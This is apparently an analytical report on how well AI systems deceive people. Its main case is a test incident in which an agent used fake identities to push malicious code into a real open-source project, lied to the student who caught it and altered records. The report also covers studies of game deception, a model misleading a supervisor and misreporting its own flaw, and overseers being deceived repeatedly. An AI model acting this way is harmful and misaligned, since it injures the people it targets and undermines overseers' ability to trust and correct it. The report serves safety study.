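The most serious run, with Mythos 5, lasted 34.5 hours. The agent searched the internet for terms connected with the fictional network. Gooding explains in *UK Cyber Test* that coincidental matches led it to two developers who had nothing to do with the test. The agent wrongly concluded that one of their programs would update itself inside the simulated network, and that malicious code in the program would therefore give it access.

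The program was open source, so anyone could read the code and propose changes. But a maintainer, someone who runs the project, had to accept a change before it took effect. The agent therefore had to get a human to approve a harmful change.

It researched the maintainers and created accounts under false names. One account offered a bug fix that contained hidden malicious code. Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas who was looking for projects to put on his CV, spotted the code and posted a warning.

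The agent replied that its code was harmless. Soon afterwards a second account, under the name of a German engineer called Lena Brandt, said she had reviewed the change and found nothing wrong. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a summary of the agent's reasoning, which shows that it timed this comment to look independent. The agent also wrote to the maintainers under invented names, but AISI could not establish whether they opened the messages.

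As the challenge continued, the agent edited its earlier posts and altered the record of its code changes. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent replaced the malicious code with a new version while claiming to have fixed an accident.

Demir told Reuters (2026) that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". But he had tested the code in an isolated environment, and when he asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot about it, Claude agreed that it was malicious. He stood by his warning, and the maintainer refused the change.

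Demir didn't learn that he had been arguing with an AI until AISI contacted him. He had assumed his opponent was human "because it was clearly lying to me".

### Where the deception failed

The agent used all four skills, and it also tried to keep the deception going after someone had challenged it.

| What the agent did | Skill | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| Researched the maintainers | Knowledge of people | It learned who they were and how to reach them, but they had no connection with its task |
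| Hid malicious code in a useful fix and called it harmless | Believable falsehoods | Demir found the code and tested it |
| Invented a second reviewer who seemed independent | Theory of mind | Demir began to doubt himself, but kept his warning up |
| Argued in public and wrote to the maintainers | Persuasion | The maintainer refused the change |
| Edited its posts and blamed an accident | Keeping the deception going | Demir had already seen the original code |

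The social side of the deception worked fairly well. Demir believed both accounts belonged to real people, and their two confident replies made him wonder whether he was being unfair. Inventing a second reviewer also required some understanding of Demir, since someone who dismisses one stranger's denial may hesitate when another stranger agrees with it.

The agent's deception failed because it flatly denied something that Demir could check for himself. Its later excuse about an accident was better because it fitted what he had found, but the agent had already told a different story. In the quiz and conspiracy experiments, people had nothing comparable to test, so they mostly had to judge how convincing the AI sounded.

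Checking was also risky. According to Gooding, Demir's test briefly gave the agent control of the isolated environment in which he ran the code. The agent found no passwords there and couldn't get out. If he had run the code on his ordinary computer, the test might have helped the attack.

The agent's biggest mistake, made before it deceived anyone, was to think the project was linked to the simulated network. It wasn't, so the agent's skill with people could not have advanced its task even if the maintainer had accepted the code. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that the confusion came partly from an email domain that the agent had also seen in records on its own test system.

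No human attacker tried the same thing under the same conditions, so the incident doesn't show how Mythos 5 compares with people. The security researcher Piergiorgio Ladisa told Reuters of at least one earlier case in which human hackers tried to trick a maintainer into accepting malicious code.

AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed, but said that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant. An agent can also approach many projects, so one project's refusal is weak evidence of how the agent would do over many attempts.

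### How much the test conditions explain

AISI had made the test permissive to see the most the models could do. It switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, gave the agents open internet access, and did not tell them to avoid deceiving people. It also had no system for monitoring their actions in real time. Ordinary customers can't use the models in this configuration.

Some of the instructions also contained a mistake. In the two most serious Mythos 5 runs, the prompt ruled out the intended way into the network, so the agent had reason to think it couldn't succeed by staying within the test. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking limits. But agents also went beyond the test in some runs with correct instructions.

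Several commentators blame the set-up more than the model. The security expert Bruce Schneier read the published prompt and concluded that the agents had found loopholes in the rules rather than breaking them, "like a genie" (*More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, 2026). The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell was blunter in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks."

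These are good arguments against describing the agent as a rebel. They matter less for judging its skill, because removing a filter doesn't make a model able to invent a convincing reviewer. The open internet let the agent reach people to deceive, but it chose them and devised the identities itself, whereas GPT-4.5 needed a ready-made persona to win the Turing test.

This case also differed from other accidents that summer because the agent chose to deceive people. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* explains that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into real systems during other tests, but without trying to deceive anyone.

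### Whether the agent thought its targets were real

The agent referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise, but at other points its reasoning suggested that it was dealing with the real world. In November, AISI published a further investigation of this question, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers reconstructed the incident in a simulation so that the new runs couldn't affect anyone.

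During a long task, an agent works partly from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information, each indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test or that the internet connection was real. Then they did two things separately:

1. They let Mythos 5 continue the task, and recorded whether it went on with the attack.
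2. They asked it directly whether the attack would harm a real person and whether the test allowed it.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But it continued the attack in all 25 runs that included all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

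The agent's arguments that the maintainer wasn't real were poor. When asked about this, it cited a file of instructions for AI coding assistants in 90% of its answers, though many real programmers keep one. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the setting was fictional. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all favouring the conclusion that would let the agent carry on, and called this "motivated reasoning". Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* uses the same term and also blames poor operational security.

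Under a behavioural definition of deception, the agent was trying to deceive Demir whether or not it thought he was real. Its belief about him matters more for predicting when it would deceive someone again. An agent that treats people as fictional whenever they are in its way could deceive them without ever stating an intention to harm anyone.

This could also make it harder to catch. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that Anthropic's monitoring system would probably have missed similar behaviour in one of the company's incidents, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable. Such reasoning gives an overseer a false account but contains no plan to mislead them.

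The evidence about reasoning is uncertain because it relies on what models write about themselves. According to The Record, during the original incident the smaller model that summarises Mythos 5's reasoning refused to continue because the plans involved manipulating people. AISI took this as evidence that the reasoning really was deceptive.

To find out whether other models would behave the same way, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated scenarios with similar challenges. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the test.

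| Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 | 0% |

These figures measure how often models attempt such an attack. Because the people in the scenarios were simulated too, the figures can't establish how often an attack would succeed. GPT-6 Astra's figure is especially hard to interpret, since the model's output in 89% of its runs included a statement that its tool results were fabricated.

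Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, which may mean that the company has largely fixed the problem. But they were also much more likely to recognise a test of their conduct, and they might behave differently when they didn't suspect one. Mythos 5 rarely voiced that suspicion. When it held back from an attack, it gave mostly practical reasons, such as being unable to create an account.

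## Keeping a deception going over time

In the July incident, Mythos 5 first called its code harmless and later blamed an accident, so anyone who had read both messages could tell that at least one was false. A lie that only has to work once doesn't carry this risk of contradiction. Most experiments on AI deception end within an hour, which leaves little time for earlier statements to expose a lie. An AI that misled its overseers about a long project might have to keep its account consistent for weeks while they read its records and asked others about the same events.

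### A false delivery date

Suppose a supplier promised to ship a pump by 3 June but shipped it on 10 June. Priya, the supplier's account manager, wants to avoid a penalty, so she tells the customer that the pump left on time and the carrier was slow. The customer believes her. Over the next month, three other accounts of the shipment turn up.

| Account | What it contains | What Priya has to explain |
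|---|---|---|
| Invoice | The date 10 June, because the company bills goods when they ship | Why the bill came a week after the pump left |
| Warehouse log | A pump leaving the loading dock on 10 June | Why there is no entry for 3 June |
| Sam, a colleague | A memory of testing the pump on 6 June | How Sam tested a pump that was already on a lorry |

Any new claim Priya makes to repair her story has to fit everything else. She could claim that the company always sends invoices a week late, which would explain this invoice, but the customer has older ones that match their shipping dates. She could claim that Sam tested a different pump, but then there should be a record of a second pump.

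The number of pairs that someone can compare also grows faster than the number of accounts. Four accounts of one event make 6 pairs and eight make 28, or n(n − 1)/2 pairs for n accounts. An honest manager doesn't have to worry about this, because accounts of a real event mostly agree without anyone's help.

Priya therefore has to remember what she told the customer and what she told Sam, and check each new statement against the old ones and the records. She also has to think several steps ahead, since the invoice was a problem from the moment she named a date. Sometimes she would do better to say less. If she had written only that the pump was on its way, the invoice wouldn't have contradicted her, although a customer who asks for a date and doesn't get one may become suspicious.

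### Cover stories under questioning

The simplest test of consistency is to have a model lie and then ask it a question that depends on the lie. *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks* (2025) reports such a test. When the better models lied again in reply, up to 88% of those answers were consistent with the first lie, compared with 47% and 59% for two weaker models.

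Even 88% is low for a long deception, because small error rates add up. If each of ten follow-up questions had an independent 88% chance of getting a consistent answer, all ten answers would be consistent only 28% of the time (0.88¹⁰). This is only a rough guide, since real questions aren't independent.

Kim, Im and colleagues (2026), in *PICon*, questioned AI personas for much longer. They borrowed their method from a CIA report on how the Hungarian secret police exposed false identities. An AI interviewer asked ten basic questions, such as age and family, then 40 more that built on the persona's answers. It checked claims about the outside world by searching the web, and finally repeated the ten basic questions. The team tested eight groups of ten personas, along with 63 real people who answered as themselves. The table shows results for the real people and five of the groups.

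| | Answers that didn't contradict earlier ones | Answers that addressed the question | Checked claims not refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 94% | 86% | 95% |
| DeepPersona | 98% | 62% | 98% |
| Nemotron | 97% | 71% | 97% |
| Human Simulacra | 88% | 74% | 89% |
| Character.ai | 75% | 81% | 79% |
| OpenCharacter | 54% | 11% | 70% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that no group was as consistent as real people, partly because their overall score penalises evasion. But DeepPersona and Nemotron, which both ran on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, contradicted themselves less often than people did. They also dodged more questions, which gave them fewer chances to contradict themselves, but this doesn't seem to explain the whole difference. The rate of contradictions per 100 non-evasive answers was roughly 3 for DeepPersona, 4 for Nemotron and 7 for people.

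An interrogator who looked only for contradictions would have suspected the honest people more than the best personas, which suggests that contradictions alone are a poor way to detect a false identity. The result doesn't show that AI matches humans at lying, because the people were telling the truth and nobody has put human liars through the same test.

Some contradictions were also hard to spot. One persona gave its spouse's name, later said that this person had died in 2004, and then gave 2018 as the date on the marriage certificate. The contradiction appears only when all three answers are compared.

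Pretending to be a particular real person is harder because other people know the facts. In *Who are you?*, judges found an AI more convincing than the person's own friend in 7 of 10 rounds, but preferred one of the researchers to an AI imitation in 13 of 20. Both results could easily be due to chance.

Two people telling the same lie both have to remember its details. In a simulated police interview from *PRISON* (2025), Jack and Jessica have rehearsed an alibi that involves a café. The officer notices Jack prompting Jessica, stops him, and asks her for the café's name. Jack remembers it but can no longer prompt her. The characters are simulated, so the scene doesn't show how a model would do against a real detective.

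### Hidden-role games with human players

In Werewolf, also known as Mafia, a few players are secretly on a team of werewolves that eliminates someone each night. By day, the surviving players discuss who the werewolves are and vote someone out. A werewolf has to pass as a villager for several rounds while the others watch what everyone says and how they vote.

In *CaM-Wolf* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), 16 volunteers played five games each. Every game had one person and four AI agents, which spoke through animated avatars.

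| Player | Games won | Average votes against the player per game |
|---|---|---|
| CaM-Wolf, an agent trained to work out roles | 46.8% | 0.21 |
| People | 45.2% | 0.31 |
| LSPO, another trained agent | 42.9% | 0.46 |
| Three agents without special training | 20.0–38.8% | 2.23–3.45 |

The best agent's win rate was not measurably different from people's. But the human baseline was low, because six of the 16 volunteers had never played. The win rates also combine games as a werewolf with games as a villager, and most of the players a werewolf had to fool were machines. The result therefore shows parity at the game as a whole and is only indirect evidence about deception.

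The training rewarded CaM-Wolf for identifying other players' roles correctly and for citing the behaviour that really supported its conclusion. Against untrained agents based on the same model, it won 52% of games as a villager and 88% as a werewolf. When the untrained agents played each other, villagers won 24% of games and werewolves won 76%. Learning to detect deception may have made CaM-Wolf somewhat better at deceiving too, though each figure comes from only 50 games.

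*Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) compared 35 games of Mafia played among copies of GPT-4o with 28 played among people. Another AI was given the transcripts and asked to name the two mafia players. It found at least one of them 52% of the time in the AI games and 59% of the time in the human games. Kao and colleagues conclude from this that AI deceives better than people do.

The evidence for that is weak, because a difference this small could easily be due to chance and the AI mafia only had to blend in with copies of the same model. The trend during the game also suggests the opposite, since detection of the AI mafia rose from 31% after the first day to 78% after the fourth, while detection of the human mafia rose from 46% to 63%. Few games lasted four days (nine with AI mafia and eight with human mafia), so this evidence is weak too, but it fits the idea that older models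 were good at short deceptions and worse at long ones.

Bauer (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game*, found the same weakness in Secret Hitler, a game in which hidden fascists try to pass as liberals. AI fascists often gave themselves away, and the games were about 40% shorter than human ones. Giving the models a memory or telling them to reason step by step didn't help, and their win rates as fascists fell by up to 23.2%. The models were old ones such as Llama 3.1 70B, which matched expert players' votes only 60% of the time, compared with 87% for a simple rule-based program. Models that weak might fail to use a memory that a newer model would use well.

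The worst result for AI comes from So Long Sucker, a game that John Nash and three other game theorists designed in 1950 so that nobody can win without betraying someone. According to *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*, an account of an independent project, the human won 88% of 605 complete games, each with one person against three AIs, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

In earlier games, the AIs played each other. Gemini 3 Flash won only 9% of the shortest games, which lasted about 17 turns, but 70% of those lasting about 55. It would offer to hold other players' chips in an "alliance bank", promise to return them, and then announce that the bank had closed. GPT-OSS 120B never used the private space for planning, and its win rate fell from 67% to 20% as the games got longer. Planning seems to matter more in longer deceptions, although the models also differ in many other ways.

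Against people, Gemini 3 Flash won 3.7% of its games. The project's author infers that AI deception works on AI but not on people. However, the alliance bank came up only seven times in the games against people, so people rarely had a chance to fall for it. The AIs aimed 86% of their attacks at each other, compared with about 67% if they had chosen at random among their three opponents. People may have won mainly because the AIs were busy fighting each other. The players were volunteers from the internet, and most of the models were small, so the result is weak evidence about the best current AI.

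### Deceiving and detecting among AIs

Newer models have mostly played each other, without a human baseline. The Decoder reported on a Werewolf tournament in which GPT-5 won 96.7% of its games. As a werewolf, it manipulated the other players at a rate of 93% on both the first and second days, which no other model sustained.

In *QUACK*, Yuan, Song and colleagues (2026) tested three newer models in a game like Among Us. Six players move around a map doing small jobs, and one of them is an impostor who tries to kill the others without getting caught. The software records where everyone goes, so the researchers could check almost everything players said about their movements.

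| Model | Games won as the impostor | Games won as the crew |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.2% | 71.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.8% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13.3% | 74.4% |

The two columns aren't directly comparable, since one impostor faces five opponents. Yuan and colleagues conclude that even the best models lie crudely. About 22% of the impostors' checkable claims were false. Only 1.3% of those falsehoods were close to the truth, such as claiming to have been somewhere the whole time after a brief visit, and the rest contradicted the record outright.

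That may be too harsh, because the other players couldn't see the record, so an impostor gained little by staying close to it. Honest players were also wrong in about 15% of their claims about where they had been and whom they had seen, so a false statement was only weak evidence of guilt. After meetings in which the impostor told a checkable lie, the crew voted the impostor out 75% of the time. Overseers who have the records could catch such lies much more easily, as Priya's customer could with the warehouse log.

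Win rates can also fail to show how a player won, because an impostor who kills quickly may not need to convince anyone. Mirakhor (2026) tries to separate quick killing from successful deception by using a version of Among Us in which players report their beliefs at fixed points.

Researchers disagree about whether AI is better at deceiving than at detecting deception. *Among Us*, a study of 18 models, found that those trained with reinforcement learning (training by reward) were comparatively much better at deceiving. But in *Lies We Can See* (2026), models that did well as impostors also tended to do well as crew, with a correlation of 0.71 across 12 models. *SocialGym* (2026) found that some models were better at deceiving and others at detecting, even within one game. The studies used different games and models, so there may be no general answer.

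Developers can train models to detect deception in these games. *Multi-agent KTO* (2025) used records of 51 Werewolf games to compare how often people and models voted for the right player. People were correct 76.7% of the time, and the best trained model did better. In *AVCORP* (2026), a trained detector named both hidden opponents, and nobody else, in 18 of 25 games similar to Avalon, another hidden-role game. Guessing would have succeeded about one time in six.

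### Saying less

Choosing when to stay quiet is the least tested part of a long deception. Kao and colleagues' agents could decide at each moment whether to send a message or wait. They rarely held back. An average AI game contained 269 messages of 110 words each, while an average human game contained 73 messages of six words. That is almost 70 times as much text, all of it available for someone to compare. (o3 also gave away too much in MindGames.)

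*Time to Talk* (2025) puts an agent that chooses when to speak into Mafia games with people, but points out that researchers lack data on the right moments to speak. Without such data, it is hard to tell whether a model's silence is well timed or just means it has no useful message to add.

A deceiver who wants neither to lie outright nor to stay silent can be vague. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), AI impostors in Among Us misled others mostly with vague statements, and relied on these more as suspicion grew. The kind of deception they used didn't reliably predict whether they won. *Lies We Can See* found almost no vagueness and many outright falsehoods. Its players could also mislead others through actions such as pretending to work, so they may have had less need to be vague.

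### Simulated jobs

Unlike players in a game that involves lying, employers usually expect honesty. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LH-Deception*, gave 11 models a simulated consulting job with 14 connected tasks, from estimating the size of a market to writing a launch plan. An AI supervisor reviewed each task, allowing up to three attempts, and kept a running score of how much it trusted the model. Unexpected events added pressure, such as investors threatening to withdraw $500,000 unless they got a report within two weeks.

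After the job, another AI read the whole record and looked for deception. It flagged the smallest share of interactions for Claude Sonnet 4 (21%) and the largest for an older version of DeepSeek V3 (79%). A version released five months later had a rate of 34%. The two models that the team studied more closely generally deceived more under higher pressure, although GPT-4o became more honest at the highest level.

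Some deceptions grew over several tasks. The worker drifted from its instructions, the supervisor failed to stop it, and the worker eventually invented information. In one case, the supervisor repeatedly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to cite its sources more precisely. The model claimed to have "internalized" the requirement but kept failing to meet it.

These rates measure how often models misled the supervisor, not how skillfully. They may also include honest mistakes, since a model that claims to have followed an instruction may be wrong about its own work. No people did the same job, so there is no human baseline.

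Models that deceived more ended up with much less of the supervisor's trust, and the older DeepSeek V3 scored below −0.75 on a scale from −1 to 1. This suggests that frequent deception didn't keep the supervisor happy, though bad work could also have lowered trust. Reading the whole record revealed 7.1% more deception than looking only at the step after each unexpected event. Some of the extra cases were omissions or false statements that came several turns later.

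### Memory, time and many copies

Forgetting is probably the weakness that is shrinking fastest. Better models kept to their first lie more often, GPT-5 manipulated other players as effectively on the second day as on the first, and Mythos 5's most serious run lasted more than a day. Developers also have strong reasons to improve memory and planning, because long honest projects need them too. But the summaries that agents rely on during long tasks can omit a detail that an earlier lie depends on.

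Better memory doesn't stop other people's records from contradicting a lie. Priya could remember every word she had told the customer and still have no good answer to Sam. This difficulty depends on how many independent accounts exist and whether anyone compares them, so it won't necessarily shrink as models improve.

AI has some advantages that no person has. If a model has access to the full conversation, it can reread every earlier statement before each reply, and it doesn't get bored or annoyed. When Kim and colleagues repeated their ten basic questions, real people lost points partly because some replied that they had already answered. Most of the AI personas answered again and scored about as well as people or better.

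An AI can also run as many copies. Copies with access to the same notes could tell the same story without rehearsing, but copies without shared notes often disagree. Kim and colleagues asked AI personas the same basic questions, about things like age and family, in two separate sessions, with no memory of the first session in the second. The average share of matching answers ranged from 31% to 92% across the eight groups. Removing the randomness from the models' choice of words and shuffling the questions raised the best group only to 95%. People didn't take this test, and they couldn't take it in the same form because they can't be made to forget the first interview.

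Copies therefore give overseers more evidence to check. Eight copies that handled the same shipment would leave eight sets of messages and 28 pairs of accounts to compare. An overseer could also ask several fresh copies the same question, and none would know what the others had answered. If copies relied on shared notes to keep their accounts consistent, those notes would also be evidence.

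## Whether these skills are enough without human-level general ability

The argument that AI could deceive people before it equals them in general has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Deceiving someone depends on a few skills: theory of mind, knowledge of people, writing believable falsehoods, and persuasion.
2. AI already matches or exceeds people at those skills.
3. AI can have those skills without human-level general capability.
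4. So AI could deceive people effectively while its general capability is still below theirs.

The conclusion follows only if all three premises hold for the same kind of deception and the same kind of victim. The evidence for the second premise comes mostly from short typed exchanges with laypeople, so extending the conclusion to an overseer who follows a project for months would require more evidence.

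The argument also concerns only ability, not willingness. GPT-5.2 seldom promoted conspiracy theories when researchers asked it to, but that doesn't show that it writes badly.

The first premise is probably the weakest, because a deception can fail for reasons unrelated to social skill. Mythos 5 made up a convincing second reviewer in July 2026, but the software project it was attacking had no connection with its task. Suppose a deception requires four social steps, each of which the AI gets right 95% of the time, and one judgement about the world, such as which project to attack, which it gets right 20% of the time. If the five are independent, the deception succeeds about 16% of the time (0.95⁴ × 0.2). Perfect social skill would raise this only to 20%, while getting the judgement right 60% of the time would raise it to 49%.

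### How Altman's prediction has fared

In October 2023, Sam Altman predicted that superhuman persuasion would come "well before" superhuman general intelligence, and his prediction has held up fairly well. Within three years AI was beating champion debaters and professional canvassers in typed conversation, and no AI is yet better than people at everything.

AI is superhuman at persuasion in the sense that it beats the best people researchers could recruit by about 4 to 6 points out of 100. The first version of OpenAI's safety framework set a much stricter standard, calling persuasion "critical" if a model's content was "strong enough to convince almost anyone" to act on a belief against their own interests. An average shift of 13 points, most of which fades within a year, falls far short of that standard.

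AI became skilled at mathematics at about the same time as persuasion, although there was a decent reason to expect mathematics to come first. People have depended on persuading each other for far longer than they have depended on proofs, so human persuasion should be harder to beat. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, reports that the model had already helped to solve long-open mathematical problems. Altman was right that superhuman persuasion would come before superhuman general ability, partly because AI has become superhuman at many particular skills before becoming superhuman in general.

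Altman also expected "some very strange outcomes", and Tadepalli finds little sign of these in elections or on social media. Tadepalli compares Altman's post with one from October 2026 in which Elon Musk predicted that many people, perhaps including himself, would fall for "super persuasive super intelligences". In Musk's prediction, persuasion and general intelligence arrive together, so it doesn't support the idea that persuasion comes first.

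### General capability in late 2026

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its release in November. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and concludes that Fable almost qualifies. Fable worked out how to turn a tiny keyboard into a games console without public instructions, and wrote six games for it. It also produced a business plan that would have impressed Mollick from a team of MBA students.

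But Fable's taste and judgement were uneven. When Mollick asked it to rebuild a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, its first version was accurate but joyless. It confidently explained the rhythm and word choice of poems without considering what Auden had said about them. Fable fixed each problem within minutes, but it hadn't identified any of them itself.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested models on its own staff's work. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results against the standards they apply to each other, and a score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026,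 *We tried to automate Epoch*).

In November Epoch tested six newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, 17 points above GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

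Results are similar for paid freelance work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* covers the Remote Labor Index, in which human judges compare an AI's finished project with a professional's and decide whether a client would accept the AI's work. The best AI succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index began and on 15.8% by mid-2026.

| Test | Best result |
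|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4, very hard mathematics | 98% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| *Slay the Spire*, a strategy video game, at base difficulty | Over 90% of runs won |
| Remote Labor Index | 15.8% of projects (Claude Fable 5) |
| Epoch's own work, November | No task at the employee standard |

Current AI is below human level compared with professionals doing their whole job, but mostly not compared with a representative adult, who couldn't do most of these tasks at all. Some people think AI has already reached human level. According to the newsletter Latent Space, OpenAI's Greg Brockman said at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that AGI had arrived. Leading models are far better than people at some hard things and unreliable at parts of ordinary professional work. None of them excels at deception while being mediocre at everything else.

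These weaknesses matter for deception. In one of Epoch's October tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget (the amount of text they could produce) too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It reported these failures as a key finding about the other models, not as a flaw in its own set-up. In November, the models tended to rely on their first attempts and to prefer their own output to better human work. A deceiver with these habits would be bad at judging how its story looks to others, and would probably leave in a detail that exposes the lie.

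However, people who supervise such a model get used to confident reports that contain mistakes. If GPT-6 Astra had deliberately set the token budget too low to make another model look weak, the report could have read the same.

### Whether the skills need general capability

Developers can make a model more persuasive without improving all its other abilities. A small Llama model became as persuasive as the older GPT-4o once a reward model was used to select its replies, and post-training has mattered more to persuasiveness than model size. The evidence that persuasion can be improved separately is good for short conversations but gets weaker as the deception gets longer.

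General capability doesn't rise evenly across skills. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks Epoch's index down by subject. GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics with 170, but scored 164 in software engineering, three points behind Fable 5.1. If progress can differ between skills as closely related as mathematics and programming, persuasion can probably also advance separately from other skills.

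The social skills may not transfer between domains either. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) reports, based on experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, that success at manipulating people in one domain did not predict success in another. A model's high score for manipulating people about investments is therefore weak evidence of how well it would mislead someone about medicine, and even weaker evidence of how safe its successor would be.

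*The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2025) describes debate as requiring both good communication and the ability to adapt strategically as the conversation changes. AI's lead over expert persuaders seems to depend mostly on communication, since the lead disappeared when researchers held the AI to human speed and length. Techdirt expects the lead to grow because AI's knowledge and speed keep improving. That is plausible, but general progress also brings those improvements, so the same reasoning suggests that persuasion and general capability will rise together.

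Training may even favour the opposite order from the one in the argument. Developers can check a proof or a program automatically and train a model on the result millions of times. They have no such check for fuzzy tasks, whose quality is hard to measure, and Tadepalli treats it as an open question whether progress on checkable tasks will carry over to fuzzy ones. A single conversation with a questionnaire at the end is checkable enough to train a reward model, but deceiving an overseer for three months is not, because each attempt takes three months and probably nobody will grade it. AI may therefore be better than people at mathematics and programming for years before it is good at deception that lasts months.

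Developers train models on ratings of their answers, and raters sometimes approve of a convincing mistake. A model could therefore get a lot of practice at persuading the people who check its work, even if no one planned this. That practice could make the model more inclined to mislead, as well as better at it, since it would be learning to mislead whenever that earns a higher rating.

The most powerful kind of persuasion might not involve deception. *Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) argues that the easiest way to persuade people to do something is to find an action that is in their interests and show them the evidence. Its example is Lyndon Johnson in the US Senate, where senators sat on committees that suited them badly. Johnson treated all 203 committee seats as potential trades. He got senators the seats they wanted and gained influence in return, even though many of them disliked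 and distrusted him. An AI that knew what thousands of people wanted could arrange far more of these deals. Each person would benefit from their own deal but would prefer that the AI not become so powerful.

This is a real danger, but it doesn't support the argument from skill parity, because searching a huge space of possible trades and knowing enough about everyone's problems to solve them is close to what general capability means.

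### Strangers, daily users and overseers

The same model will find some people much easier to deceive than others.

| | Stranger | Daily user | Overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Usually refuses it | Starts the conversation | Has to read the output |
| Reason to trust the AI | Very little | A record of useful answers | Its record, plus a duty to doubt it |
| Ways to check | A web search, if they bother | Whether earlier advice worked | Tests, records, colleagues, other AIs |
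| What the AI loses if they notice | One target | One person's trust | Possibly its access to everything |

Campaigns that texted voters found that strangers are hard to reach, but there are millions of them, and none can do the deceiver much harm.

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that we should worry about AIs persuading the people who use them daily. In its example, the AI is the best adviser a busy politician has ever had, unlike the salesman the essay says people wrongly picture. The politician once ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, and the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Later the AI wants the politician to believe, falsely, that a longtime human adviser is disloyal. Over a month it supplies an analysis of the adviser's bad record, and a chief of staff mentions that the adviser has hardly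 been in the office. When the politician asks for the evidence on the other side, the AI gives the weakest counterarguments available. To the politician, the lie looks just like the AI's other surprising advice, which was correct.

The scenario is believable, but the persuasion in it isn't especially clever. It works because the AI has earned trust by being right about bills and budgets. The essay assumes AIs that outperform people at every job that can be done remotely, so the danger it describes grows with general capability. It has little bearing on a model that still needs someone to correct its charts.

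People may start to trust AI before it reaches human-level general ability. The essay cites Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, who announced in January 2026 that the department would soon have leading AI models on all its networks, and a senior American general who described becoming "really close" to a chatbot. However, in Velez and colleagues' study, eight weeks of hidden persuasion by a familiar assistant barely changed anyone's politics.

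Governments also have long experience of slanted advice. Generals overstate threats and scientists push their own fields. Politicians trust these people too much or too little, and democracies have survived it. AI could be different because one system might advise the politician, the chief of staff and the think tank at once, and also summarise what they all read, so agreement among them would not be independent confirmation.

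An overseer differs from a stranger or a user. Overseers have to read the AI's output, perhaps for hours every day, but they can also check it by running the code, opening the logs, asking a colleague, or putting the same question to a fresh copy of the model. Sinan Can Demir had much the same advantage in July, when he could test the malicious code himself.

These advantages help only if the overseer uses them. Someone who reviews 200 results a day can't test them all, and will be tempted to let the AI summarise them. According to the essay, people who distrust a very capable AI will work more slowly than people who don't, and may lose out to them. Some claims, such as an AI's assessment of its successor, can't be tested quickly.

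### Repeated attempts

An AI that works for its overseers every day can try to deceive them many times, and each attempt gives them a chance to catch it. Suppose it is trying to get a false safety result accepted. On each attempt, it succeeds with probability s and the overseers catch it with probability d. If neither happens, it can try again.

Let P be the chance that it succeeds before they catch it. Either it succeeds at once, or, with chance 1 − s − d, it is back where it started:

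P = s + (1 − s − d) × P

Solving for P gives:

P = s / (s + d)

The table uses invented values. Its last column, 1 / (s + d), is the average number of attempts until one of the two outcomes occurs.

| Success per attempt (s) | Capture per attempt (d) | Success before capture | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 5% | 4.8 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 20% | 4.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 17% | 16.7 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 50% | 10.0 |

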